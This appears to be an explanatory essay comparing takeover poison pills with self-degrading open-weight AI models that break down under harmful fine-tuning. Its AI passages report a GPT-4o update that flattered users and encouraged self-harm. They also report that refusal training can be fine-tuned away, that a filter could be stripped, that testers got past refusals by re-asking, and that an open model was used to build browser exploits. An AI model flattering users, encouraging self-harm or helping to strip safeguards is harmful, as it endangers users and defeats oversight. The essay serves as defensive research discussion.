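# Poison pills and self-degrading open-weight models: when a defence that destroys value deters an attacker

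## Hostile takeovers, open-weight models and the comparison between them

A poison pill, which lawyers call a shareholder rights plan, is a defence that a company's board adopts against a hostile takeover, an attempt to gain control of the company without the board's agreement. If an unapproved buyer's holding passes a set size, every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares at a discount, which leaves the buyer with a smaller stake than it paid for. Martin Lipton, a takeover lawyer, devised the poison pill in 1982.

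Self-degrading models are a newer idea from AI research. Some developers publish the files that make up an AI model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. These models are usually called open-weight. An attacker can train one further to make it comply with dangerous requests that its developer had taught it to refuse. If the model is self-degrading, that extra training also ruins much of its usefulness, so the model may comply but does little well. Researchers also call such models "self-destructing" or "self-destructive".

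Poison pills and self-degrading models both threaten to spoil what the attacker wants. Developers have very little experience with self-degrading models, so it makes sense to ask what they can learn from boards' four decades of experience with poison pills. Answering that requires some background on both defences.

### How a bidder gets round a board

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to part of any profits the company pays out and, usually, to a vote. The shareholders of a large company are too many and too scattered to run it, so they elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, oversees the business and negotiates any merger. In a friendly takeover, the bidder and the directors agree on a price, and the directors recommend the deal to the shareholders.

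But the shares belong to the shareholders, who can generally sell them to whomever they like. A bidder whom the directors have turned away can therefore make a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from their holders at a stated price for a limited time. Suppose the shares trade at $40. The bidder offers $50 to anyone who will sell within a month, provided that the holders of more than half the shares accept. Each shareholder decides separately, and if enough of them accept, the bidder holds a majority of the votes and can in time replace the directors who rejected it.

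The other route is a proxy contest. A proxy is the authority to cast somebody else's vote. Most shareholders never attend the annual meeting, so the bidder asks them for their proxies and uses these to replace the sitting directors with its own candidates. The bidder does not need a large stake if enough other shareholders prefer its candidates. A poison pill obstructs the purchase of shares but leaves the vote mostly open. The board can cancel, or "redeem", a standard pill, so a bidder that wins the vote can hope that the new directors will do so.

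People disagree about whether boards should have this power. Defenders argue that scattered shareholders bargain badly, and that a pill forces the bidder to negotiate with directors, who can hold out for a higher price or look for a rival buyer. Critics reply that it also protects managers whom shareholders would like to replace. On either view, directors cannot choose who buys the company's shares, so they use the pill to penalise anyone who buys too many.

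### What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. To run the model, a computer combines these numbers with the user's text to calculate a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, along with the commands for installing it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where customers can send it requests and receive answers but can't obtain the weights.

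Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights somewhat and costs far less than the original training. Most fine-tuning is harmless. For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on its own documents to make it better at the firm's work. Developers use similar methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

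A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this often makes refusal training easy to reverse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

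Safeguards outside the weights work no better. A developer can ship a filter that blocks output that looks harmful, but the filter runs on the user's machine, so the user can remove it. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that users could remove this filter by deleting a few lines of code. One user posted a tutorial on how to do it, supposedly in five seconds.

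A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after a bad release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could share them.

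Monitoring fails for the same reason. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse in their requests and ban offenders, but a downloaded copy runs on private hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

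Legal restrictions help only marginally. Many open-weight licences forbid harmful uses, but Henderson and colleagues note that a licence works only if users respect it, or if the developer can identify them and a court can reach them. Developers can vet people before they download the weights, but a single leak defeats this. Meta released its first Llama model only to approved applicants, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

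That leaves measures the developer takes before release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Self-degrading training is another such measure. Henderson and colleagues, who proposed an early form of it, assume that powerful weights will eventually become available to almost everyone, by release or by leak, and conclude that the weights themselves need a last layer of defence built in.

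### What an attacker stands to gain in late 2026

These concerns matter more because open-weight models are no longer weak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the true gap could be larger.

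The gap looks somewhat wider in hacking. Barry puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI tested two earlier open-weight models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A model that is a few months behind can still do a good deal of harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) ran GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to find the flaws, then built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious web page. The computing for the attack cost about $1,000.

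Refusals did little to hinder such work. In AISI's tests one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times and did not need to fine-tune anything.

### What the two defences share

A company that sells shares to the public gives up control over who owns them, just as a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses them and for what. Neither can any longer deny an attacker access, so each builds its defence into the thing the attacker wants.

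The two defences work the same way. Before any particular attack has succeeded, the defender sets up damage that a specific event will trigger, such as a bidder's stake passing 20% of the shares or a round of training on harmful examples, and hopes that the event never happens. A board that adopts a pill wants the bidder to negotiate or go away. A developer that releases a self-degrading model wants attackers to conclude that harmful fine-tuning is a waste of effort. Henderson and colleagues aim to make the harmful task take so much effort to teach that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch.

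They do not mention takeovers, though. They say the name was inspired more generally by mechanisms that stop an adversary from using a captured tool. Two web searches and one search of a preprint server turned up no published work that compares self-degrading models with poison pills. That is too few searches to show that none exists, but the comparison clearly has no established literature, and nobody should assume that conclusions about boards and bidders also apply to developers and downloaders.

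### Four questions for the comparison

How far the lessons of poison pills apply to self-degrading open-weight models depends on who bears the loss, what counts as a trigger, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the attacker can copy the target.

A standard poison pill moves value from the bidder to the other shareholders and leaves the company as a whole worth what it was, although people tend to imagine that the company harms itself to become less attractive. When a self-degrading model breaks down, the attacker loses the use of that copy and nobody else gains anything. This makes the model closer to corporate defences that lower the value of the company itself, for instance by loading it with debt. A firm that fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose could also suffer the damage, if the defence misclassifies its data as an attack.

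A poison pill is triggered at a shareholding threshold set in a legal document, and a bidder can stop just short of it. Harmful use of a model has no such threshold, so the developer of a self-degrading model has to decide in advance which uses count as harmful, collect examples of them, and train the model so that fine-tuning on similar examples degrades it. Henderson and colleagues assume that the developer knows the harmful use and has data for it. An attacker has no reason to use similar data or the fine-tuning methods the developer anticipated.

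A board can redeem its pill, and much of the pill's use in bargaining depends on this, since the directors can offer to redeem it if a bidder raises the price. The developer of a published model cannot disarm the copies already released, even for a user it trusts. The attacker, however, has all the model's weights and can try to repair them. Henderson and colleagues concede that an attacker could reset parts of a blocked model to escape the trap, though resetting too much would throw away the expensive training that made the model worth taking. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the work onerous enough to deter an attacker.

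An attacker can copy an open-weight model, and takeovers have no real equivalent to this. A bidder that triggers a pill has spent real money on a stake in the only company of its kind, and it cannot undo the trigger and try a different approach. Someone who downloads a model can keep the original file, work on a duplicate, and start again with other settings if the duplicate breaks down. Each new copy still contains the defence, so copying gives the attacker more attempts but no way around it. To avoid the defence, the attacker would need a version of the model without the self-degrading training, or a different model that is just as good. Henderson and colleagues saw the same difficulty with restrictions on access, since malicious users can turn to any equally capable model that is openly available.

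## How a poison pill works

A poison pill works in only a few steps, though the rights plan that sets it up can be long. The plan of Household International, an American holding company, ran to 48 pages, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985), the ruling that legitimised poison pills.

### From adoption to trigger

The board adopts the plan, generally without asking shareholders (Ruback, 1987, *An Overview of Takeover Defenses*). Household's directors adopted theirs in August 1984 by fourteen votes to two, when no one had made a bid. The company gives shareholders one right for each share they own. The American broadcaster E.W. Scripps issued the rights as a dividend when it adopted a plan after an acquisition bid in 2025, according to RTTNews' *E W Scripps Board Adopts Shareholder Rights Plan After Acquisition Bid*.

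At first the rights do nothing. They cannot trade separately, so anyone who buys a share gets the right along with it. The price for using a right, the exercise price, is normally so far above the shares' market price that nobody would want to pay it. Dormant rights don't affect the company's accounts either, according to *Share Purchase Rights Plans* (1987), a client memo from Martin Lipton's law firm, Wachtell Lipton.

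The plan also sets an ownership threshold. *The Resurgent Rights Plan* (Gerstein, Faris and Drewry, 2009) reports that 55% of the plans American companies adopted or renewed in 2008 set it at 15% of the shares, 29% at 20% and 9% at 10%. The rest set it at or near 5%, because they protected tax benefits that a company can lose if its ownership changes too much. Lawyers also have to define ownership. Household's plan covered groups as well as single buyers, so that allies could not avoid the threshold by each buying slightly less. By 2008 some plans also counted derivatives, which are contracts that give an investor the gains and losses on shares without the shares themselves.

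A bidder triggers the pill by crossing the threshold without the board's approval. Some plans have a second trigger, such as the announcement of a large tender offer. The rights then separate from the shares, typically on the tenth business day after the news becomes public, according to sample clauses from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2020). The bidder's own rights become void. The other shareholders can pay the exercise price and receive shares in the company at half their market price, which lawyers call a flip-in. The board may instead be able to exchange each right for a new share, so that nobody has to pay.

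The board can redeem the rights for a token sum until a bidder crosses the threshold. In most plans, it loses that power when that happens or shortly afterwards.

### What the bidder loses

Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $10, so its market value is $1,000 million. A bidder buys 20 million of them and crosses the threshold. Each of the other 80 million shares carries a right to buy two new shares for $10 in total.

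If everyone exercises these rights, the company issues 160 million new shares and collects $800 million. It then has 260 million shares and is worth $1,800 million (the original $1,000 million plus the $800 million in cash), or about $6.92 a share.

| | Before | After | Change, net of cash paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder's shares | $200m (20%) | $138.5m (7.7%) | −$61.5m |
| Other holders' shares | $800m (80%) | $1,661.5m (92.3%) | +$61.5m |
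| Whole company | $1,000m | $1,800m | 0 |

The bidder still has its 20 million shares, but it has lost almost a third of its money and most of its voting power. The other holders paid $800 million for their new shares and ended up $861.5 million better off, which is exactly what the bidder lost. The company still owns everything it owned before, plus the $800 million. *The Effects of Poison Pills on the Wealth of Target Shareholders* (1986), by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, also treats the value a bidder loses in a flip-in as a transfer to the other shareholders.

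The example leaves out legal fees and disruption, and it assumes investors value the new cash at its full amount. Gerstein and colleagues doubt that a company would always need so much extra capital or be able to use it.

The transfer works only because the bidder cannot take part. If it could, the company would issue 200 million new shares for $1,000 million and end up with 300 million shares worth $2,000 million, or $6.67 each. For each original share, a holder would have paid $10 and would own three shares worth $20 in total, a net value of $10. Nobody would gain or lose, and the bidder would still own 20%.

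The outcome also depends on how many of the other shareholders exercise their rights. If the holders of only 40 million shares do so, the price settles at about $7.78, the bidder loses $44 million, and the shareholders who did nothing lose $89 million between them. Every shareholder therefore has a strong reason to exercise, and the threat is credible because the people who carry it out profit from it. But they need cash to exercise. Gerstein and colleagues add that some might rationally wait until their rights are about to expire, and until then nobody would know how many shares the company was going to have.

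An exchange avoids these problems because the company gives every holder except the bidder one new share for each share they own, without waiting for anyone to decide or pay. In the example, there are then 180 million shares, still worth $1,000 million in total, or $5.56 each. The bidder's stake falls to 11.1%, a smaller drop than before, but the bidder loses more money, about $89 million, because no new cash comes in to support the share price.

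These amounts depend on the exercise price, which the example sets unusually low. Household's was $100 when its shares traded at around $30. With a high exercise price, each right buys many more shares, and Gerstein and colleagues expect an ordinary flip-in to dilute the bidder considerably more than an exchange. They suggest that a board that chooses the milder exchange, as the software company Selectica did when a competitor triggered its pill in 2008, may find it easier to convince a court that it acted reasonably. But they advise boards not to announce that choice in advance, because doing so could weaken the deterrent.

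### Lipton's first plans

The earliest pills worked differently because Lipton designed them to counter two-tier offers. In these, the bidder paid one price for just enough shares to win control, then used its majority to force a merger in which the remaining shareholders got less. Suppose the shareholders think their company is worth $60 a share, and a bidder offers $55 for half the shares and plans to pay $40 for the rest. A shareholder who refuses $55 while others accept may end up with $40, so people sell even though they would all do better if they all refused.

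Lipton later said he had the idea in December 1982, while helping the energy company El Paso resist a bid from the railroad Burlington Northern. El Paso soon dropped that first pill in a settlement, and the SEC economists noted that the pill apparently did not get the company better terms.

In June 1983 Lipton described the plan in a memo to clients. The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan*, a history written from his side, lists three early users: Bell & Howell, ENSTAR and Lenox. During the fight over Lenox, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Wall Street was calling the defence a poison pill. Lipton hated the name. According to the archive, he had wanted a defence that left the company's value intact, because alternatives such as borrowing heavily to buy back shares could hurt a company as much as the bid they were meant to stop.

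His plan used a flip-over, which let the target's remaining shareholders buy shares in the bidder at a steep discount if the two companies merged. The bidder had to honour these rights because it took on the target's obligations in the merger. A flip-over dilutes the bidder's own shareholders, whereas a flip-in dilutes the bidder's stake in the target.

Under Household's plan, if a merger followed the trigger, each right let its holder buy $200 of the bidder's stock for $100. The SEC economists illustrated the cost with an example from Harvard professor Michael Jensen's testimony against the plan. Household had 60 million shares trading at about $30. A bidder might expect to win control by offering $45 a share, or $2.7 billion in all. But if the holders of 10% of the shares kept their rights, the merger would cost the bidder an extra $600 million, or an extra $1.2 billion if the holders of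 20% did.

Holding out would also be sensible. Someone who sold a share and its right would get $45, while someone who kept both until the merger could get $145: $45 for the share and a $100 profit on the right. Every shareholder would want the others to sell. To be sure of buying all the shares and rights, the bidder would have to offer slightly more than $145 for each pair, or about $8.7 billion for a company that the market had valued at $1.8 billion.

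### How Goldsmith took Crown Zellerbach

The flip-over depended on a merger. A bidder content to control the company without buying out the minority shareholders could ignore it. Lipton's firm knew this, and later said it had held back from a stronger version until a court had ruled on the idea.

Sir James Goldsmith, an Anglo-French financier, exploited the gap in 1985. Crown Zellerbach, a forest-products company in San Francisco, had issued flip-over rights in July 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1.13 Billion Bid for All of Zellerbach* (1985), Goldsmith offered more than $41.625 a share for the whole company, about $1.13 billion, on condition that the board redeemed the rights. He held 8.6% of the shares and threatened a proxy fight if the directors refused to neutralise the pill, according to the same newspaper's *Zellerbach Preps for 'Battle Royale'*.

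The directors refused. Goldsmith dropped his tender offer and bought a majority of the shares on the open market at an average price of $41. He triggered the pill when his stake crossed 20%, but he had no plans for a merger, so no one could use the discount. Triggering the pill even hurt the company, because the rights could no longer be redeemed and stood in the way of a friendly merger with anyone else. The plan also placed only weak limits on asset sales, so Goldsmith was able to sell most of the company's assets once he had control.

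The SEC economists called this the flip-over's "Achilles Heel". Wachtell Lipton, which was defending its own product, agreed that the pill had not kept Goldsmith out, but argued that it had given the board more than five months to act and had protected the remaining shareholders from being forced out at his price. Nine months after Goldsmith won control, another paper company, James River, took over part of the business for stock worth about $48 a share, almost 20% more than he had paid on average. A single case can't show how much of that gain came from the pill.

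### The court's approval in 1985

Meanwhile, John Moran had challenged the Household plan in court. He was one of the two directors who had voted against it, and the chairman of Household's largest shareholder, which had discussed buying the company. He argued that Delaware law did not allow a board to issue such rights, that the plan took away shareholders' right to receive tender offers, and that it would obstruct proxy contests. The SEC supported him after its commissioners voted three to two to get involved. It thought the plan would deter almost every hostile tender offer.

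The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Household on 19 November 1985. It answered the SEC by pointing to Goldsmith, who had just won control of a company that had a similar plan. It also listed other ways a bidder could get past the pill, such as gathering a group holding up to 19.9% of the shares and asking the remaining shareholders to help it remove the board.

The judges also found that the pill "does not destroy the assets of the corporation", takes no money out of the company and leaves its finances as flexible as before. They thought it did less harm to a company's value than a defence that adds debt or sells off a prize asset. This difference, which the worked example quantifies, was part of the legal case for allowing pills in 1985.

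The court judged only the adoption of a plan when nobody had made a bid, and it expressly left open whether a board could keep a pill in place against a particular offer. It also relied partly on Goldsmith's success, so some of its reassurance would not apply to a pill that stopped buyers like him.

### How flip-in rights closed the gap

Flip-ins were designed to do that. Wachtell Lipton first added a limited version, which applied only if a buyer with 20% or more of the shares used its position to enrich itself at the company's expense. After the Household ruling, many companies adopted broader flip-ins that took effect at a set level of ownership, at first usually between 30% and 50%.

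A flip-in pill takes effect without a merger. If Crown Zellerbach's plan had included one, Goldsmith would have faced dilution as soon as he crossed the threshold, however he had bought his shares. Ruback rated both kinds of pill as severe defences, but considered flip-ins slightly more effective because they stop gradual purchases like Goldsmith's.

Flip-in plans were also riskier in court, because they openly discriminate against one shareholder. Lipton had left them out of his first plans because he feared judges would reject them, and by 1987 courts had ruled both ways. That July his firm recommended a flip-in triggered at 20% ownership, but with a provision that let a bidder offering cash for all the shares at a fair price ask for a shareholder vote on whether to redeem the rights. By then more than 450 companies had adopted some kind of rights plan, including about a third of the Fortune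 500.

The flip-in has since become standard, often alongside a flip-over for mergers. Thresholds have also fallen, and Morrison Foerster's *2020 Poison Pill Recap and Current Trends* puts the usual figure at 10% or 15%.

### Why the board keeps the power to redeem

A pill that nobody could cancel would block every large purchase, including those the board wanted. Crown Zellerbach had this problem after Goldsmith crossed the threshold. The power to cancel, or "redeem", the pill lets the board decide which bidder can go ahead and on what terms.

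Suppose a bidder would pay up to $13 a share for the company in the worked example but opens at $11. Without a pill, it could take that offer straight to the shareholders and might win. With a pill, it has to persuade the directors to redeem the rights, and they can hold out for $12.50 or look for a rival who will pay more. If they reach a deal, redemption costs almost nothing. At $0.0001 per right, the price in Morrison Foerster's sample clause, cancelling 100 million rights costs $10,000. Household's price of 50 cents per right was high by later standards. The SEC economists thought pills were so effective mainly because redemption was cheap and a bidder that went ahead without redemption faced a huge cost.

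When directors can redeem the pill also matters. If they could always redeem it after it was triggered, a bidder might cross the threshold first and then press them to redeem it, knowing that enforcement would bring lawsuits and disruption. Gerstein and colleagues make this argument about pills that protect tax benefits, some of which let the board waive the trigger afterwards. They would rather remove that option, so that buyers have to ask the board before buying.

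Until then, the board can usually cancel the rights or change their terms. Under the terms in a 2024 company filing on the website CapEdge, for example, the board can amend the rights without the holders' consent. But in *Moran* the court warned that directors facing a real bid may not arbitrarily refuse to redeem the rights, and that judges would assess their decision when the time came.

A board sometimes cancels its pill shortly before shareholders vote on the directors. Lifeway Foods, an American dairy company, cancelled its controversial pill in June 2026, days before such a vote was due (Bhowmik, 2026, *Lifeway removes 'poison pill' ahead of shareholders' meeting*).

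## Defences that lower the value of the company itself

*Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022) broadly defines a takeover defence as anything a company does that makes control of it cost more or bring less benefit. A standard poison pill adds to the cost. Some boards have instead cut the benefit, by selling a valuable part of the company or committing it to large payments if it changes hands. In the extreme version, known as scorched earth, a board damages the company until nobody wants to buy it. The name comes from armies that burn crops and towns so that an invader finds nothing to use.

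### Selling the crown jewels

A company's crown jewel is the division or asset that a bidder most wants, and selling it can remove the reason for the bid. If the board sells a $600 million division for $600 million in cash, the company is no poorer, and only a bidder who had some special use for the division loses. The company loses value when the board sells the division for less than it is worth, or gives a friendly buyer an option to purchase it cheaply.

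The cosmetics company Revlon did this in October 1985. Pantry Pride, a smaller company run by Ronald Perelman, had been bidding for it since August. Revlon's directors preferred the investment firm Forstmann Little, which offered $57.25 a share on the condition that it could buy two Revlon divisions, Vision Care and National Health Laboratories, for $525 million if any other buyer acquired 40% of Revlon's shares. Revlon's own bankers thought the divisions were worth $100 million to $175 million more than that, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). On that valuation, Forstmann would have received a discount of 16% to 25%.

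Lawyers call such an agreement a lock-up. This one would have hurt the other shareholders as well as Pantry Pride. A buyer with exactly 40% of the shares would have borne 40% of the loss. The remaining shareholders, whom the directors were supposed to protect, would have borne the other 60%, or $60 million to $105 million.

Ruback reports that share prices fell by about 2% on average in twenty cases where a company sold assets the bidder wanted, or bought assets that the bidder did not want or that would cause antitrust problems. He concludes that defences that destroy assets are "probably bad" for shareholders. But some of the fall may have happened because investors stopped expecting a takeover, which also lowers share prices. Ruback raises this problem himself when he discusses other defences.

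### Debts and payments that wait for the buyer

A board can also commit the company to pay out money if control changes. Many ordinary contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which may let a bank demand early repayment of a loan or let a customer leave if the company gets a new owner. These clauses protect the other party, but a board can use them to deter a bidder by making the payments large enough.

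PeopleSoft, a business software company, was accused of lowering its own value after its rival Oracle made a hostile offer in June 2003. Under its Customer Assurance Program, PeopleSoft promised new customers between two and five times the value of their contracts if someone bought the company within two years and then failed to support its products properly. Donald Toker, a corporate lawyer who analysed the scheme in The Middle Market in 2004, noted that customers had reason to worry because Oracle had at first suggested it might phase the products out.

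The potential refund bill grew as PeopleSoft signed more contracts. Toker cites analysts who put it at over $1 billion by January 2004, when all of PeopleSoft's shares were worth less than $8 billion. It later rose to about $2 billion, according to CRN's *J.D. Edwards Costs Drag Down PeopleSoft's Quarterly Earnings*. Oracle told a court that it might have to abandon the bid because the refunds would make it uneconomic (The Register's *Oracle chokes on PeopleSoft's poison pill* (2003)). Instead, Oracle raised its price from $16 a share in the first offer to $26.50 in the deal agreed in December 2004 (Millstone and Subramanian (2007), *Oracle v. PeopleSoft*). PeopleSoft also had an ordinary poison pill throughout, so it is hard to say how much the refunds contributed to the increase.

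Toker thought a court might well see PeopleSoft's programme of promises to customers as a scorched-earth defence. A board can redeem a poison pill for a buyer it likes, but PeopleSoft could not cancel promises already in its customers' contracts. In the version Toker describes, those promises applied to any buyer, including a friendly one.

Arlen (2006), in *Regulating Post-Bid Embedded Defenses*, defends the programme, arguing that the bid itself was hurting PeopleSoft because customers would not commit to software that Oracle might neglect. In her view, the refunds reassured customers, which let PeopleSoft keep selling and raised its value. PeopleSoft made a similar case in its *Amendment No. 39 to Schedule 14D-9* (2004), an SEC filing that refers to the programme's role in its successful third quarter. However, the company had reason to defend the programme while it was fighting a takeover.

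Both accounts may be partly right, since the same promise could bring in customers and drive away a bidder. Toker's strongest point is that PeopleSoft promised the support only if it was taken over. Customers would presumably mind losing support whoever owned the company. Toker thought a four-year guarantee that applied in all circumstances would have been almost impossible to challenge.

Debt can serve the same purpose. In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky "junk" bonds. Unocal's directors made a counteroffer. If Mesa got the shares it wanted, Unocal would buy out everyone else with debt securities worth $72 a share on paper. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985) records that a buyback at about this price would add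 $6.1 billion to $6.5 billion to the company's debts. Mesa would have won a company with this extra debt and less money to explore for oil.

Unocal's offer would take effect only if Mesa got its shares, so a shareholder who expected Mesa to succeed would rather wait for Unocal's $72 than take Mesa's $54. But if everyone waited, Mesa would not get its shares and nobody would be paid. Within a week the directors dropped the condition for 50 million shares, which meant they were now prepared to take on about $3.6 billion of debt whether or not Mesa won.

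### How a threat of damage can raise the price

In *How Target Shareholders Benefit from Value-Reducing Defensive Strategies in Takeovers*, Berkovitch and Khanna (1990) show that shareholders can gain from a defence that makes their company less valuable, provided it reduces the company's value by different amounts for different bidders. They find that in many cases, threatening to use such a defence is enough for shareholders to gain.

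A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how this could work. A company is worth $50 a share if nobody buys it. It would be worth $80 to Bidder A, largely because one division fits A's existing business, and $70 to Bidder B. A makes the first offer. The board then decides whether to sell the division, and after that B decides whether to compete, which would require spending $3 a share to investigate the company. Everyone knows these figures.

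If the board does nothing, B stays out because A can outbid it, and B would spend $3 and get nothing. A therefore has no competition and can win with an offer slightly above $50.

Now suppose the board can sell the division to an outsider for slightly less than it is worth, at a cost to the company of $2 a share. The company's value to B falls by the same $2, to $68, because B has no special use for the division. Its value to A falls by $20, to $60. B therefore enters the contest and wins at about $60, making a $5 profit after paying for its investigation.

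| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth with no takeover | Does B compete? | Price shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $80 | $70 | $50 | No | Just over $50 |
| Sale that hurts A most | $60 | $68 | $48 | Yes | About $60 |
| Damage that hurts all equally | $60 | $50 | $30 | No | Just over $30 |

The board may never have to sell anything. A can see that a low offer will lead to the sale and to B's victory, so A does better by offering slightly more than $60 at the start. The shareholders accept, and A gets an intact company that it values at $80. The threat to sell is credible because the shareholders would do better if the board carried it out than if the board gave in to a low offer.

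Damage that is the same for every bidder has no such effect. If the defence lowers the company's value to everyone by $20 a share, A can still outbid B, so B still stays out, and the shareholders end up with $30 instead of $50. A board that cared about its shareholders would not carry out that threat, and A would have no reason to believe it.

The example depends on several convenient assumptions. If B loses interest after the sale, the shareholders are left with a company worth $48 and only one bidder. If A can buy the division from its new owner, the sale may hardly hurt A. The example also assumes that the directors act for the shareholders. Directors who mainly want to keep their jobs might choose the equal damage, because it makes the company less attractive to everyone.

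This result complicates Ruback's evidence. Berkovitch and Khanna point out that share-price studies may underestimate what these defences achieve if they cover only the moment a company adopts one. A board that threatens to sell a division, gets a better offer and then keeps the division would not appear in a sample of companies that sold one.

### How much damage American courts allow

Because directors may be protecting their own positions, Delaware's courts, which hear many of the main American takeover cases, review their choice of defence under a test from the Unocal case. *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) describes how judges now apply it. They first ask whether the directors had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company. If so, they ask whether the defence is draconian, meaning that it rules out a takeover altogether or coerces the shareholders. A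 defence that does neither must still be a reasonable response to the threat.

The judges upheld Unocal's buyback despite the debt it involved. They accepted that Mesa's offer was too low and put unfair pressure on shareholders to sell. Most of Unocal's directors were independent of its management, and they had taken advice from two investment banks at a meeting that lasted nine and a half hours. The judges even let Unocal exclude Mesa from the buyback. The company would accept only a limited number of shares, so each one it bought from Mesa would have displaced another shareholder's, and the money would have helped finance the bid Unocal was resisting.

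The Delaware Supreme Court also upheld some of Revlon's defences. One was an unusual pill that would have let every shareholder except the bidder swap each share for a $65 note, repayable by the company within a year. The court considered this reasonable against Pantry Pride's early offers and found that it had helped push the bids from a low of $42 to $58.

But the judges blocked the crown-jewel agreement with Forstmann. By October it was clear that Revlon would be sold and broken up whoever won, so the directors had no independent company left to protect, and their duty was to get shareholders the best price. The judges accepted that lock-ups can be legitimate, because a new bidder may need some reward for the cost and risk of joining a contest, but Forstmann had already joined. Its option would have ended the auction in return for an offer only $1 a share higher than Pantry Pride's, and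 the judges found the real difference was smaller because of the timing of the payment.

The directors' motives counted against them too. Revlon had bought back some of its shares with notes whose terms restricted new borrowing and asset sales. When the directors agreed to waive those terms for a buyer, the notes fell from around 100 to 87.50, and holders threatened to sue. Forstmann promised to restore the notes' value. The judges concluded that the directors had cut the auction short largely to protect themselves from the noteholders' claims. A federal appeals court blocked a similar option at another American company, SCM, whose directors had agreed to sell its two main assets cheaply without finding out how big the discount was.

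The judges' reasoning fits the two-bidder example fairly well. In that example, the sale of the division brings B into a contest it would otherwise have avoided, whereas Revlon's option would have driven a willing bidder away.

Arlen and Talley (2003), however, argue in *Unregulable Defenses and the Perils of Shareholder Choice* that managers can hide defences from courts in everyday business contracts. A lease, licence or loan may include a change-of-control clause for good commercial reasons or simply to put off bidders, and a judge cannot reliably tell which. Arlen and Talley warn that if the law took away managers' power to use pills and similar defences, some might turn to these hidden ones, which could cost shareholders more. That risk is a reason to tolerate pills, even for people who dislike them.

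### Who bears the loss

These cases show that a defence can impose a loss on the attacker, lower the asset's value for everyone who owns or uses it, or lower its value only when an attacker has it.

| Defence | Who loses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard poison pill | The unapproved buyer | The other shareholders |
| Crown-jewel sale below value | Everyone who still owns shares | Whoever gets the division cheaply |
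| PeopleSoft's refunds | A buyer that cuts support | PeopleSoft's customers |
| Self-degrading model, if it works as intended | Whoever tries to use the maliciously fine-tuned copy | Nobody directly |

Unlike a standard poison pill, a crown-jewel sale below value harms the company itself. Revlon's option was designed to be triggered by a hostile buyer, but it would also have harmed shareholders who had done nothing to trigger it, because there is only one company and all its owners share the loss.

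Like a crown-jewel sale, a self-degrading model damages the asset it defends, but it is meant to ruin only the attacker's copy. That makes it resemble the selective damage that Berkovitch and Khanna describe. In their case, shareholders gain because a bidder pays more, but someone who downloads a model pays the developer nothing, so the developer gains only if the attacker gives up or fails.

PeopleSoft's refunds are the nearest corporate equivalent to a self-degrading model. In principle, a buyer that looked after the customers would owe nothing, while one that dropped the products could owe up to $2 billion. Toker doubted that the distinction would be so clear in practice, because the support obligations were complicated enough to invite lawsuits even against a buyer that honestly tried to meet them. Developers of self-degrading models similarly struggle to tell malicious fine-tuning from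 ordinary fine-tuning. If the defence also hurts innocent users, or makes the original model less capable for everybody, it is more like a crown-jewel sale.

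## What happened when bidders faced poison pills

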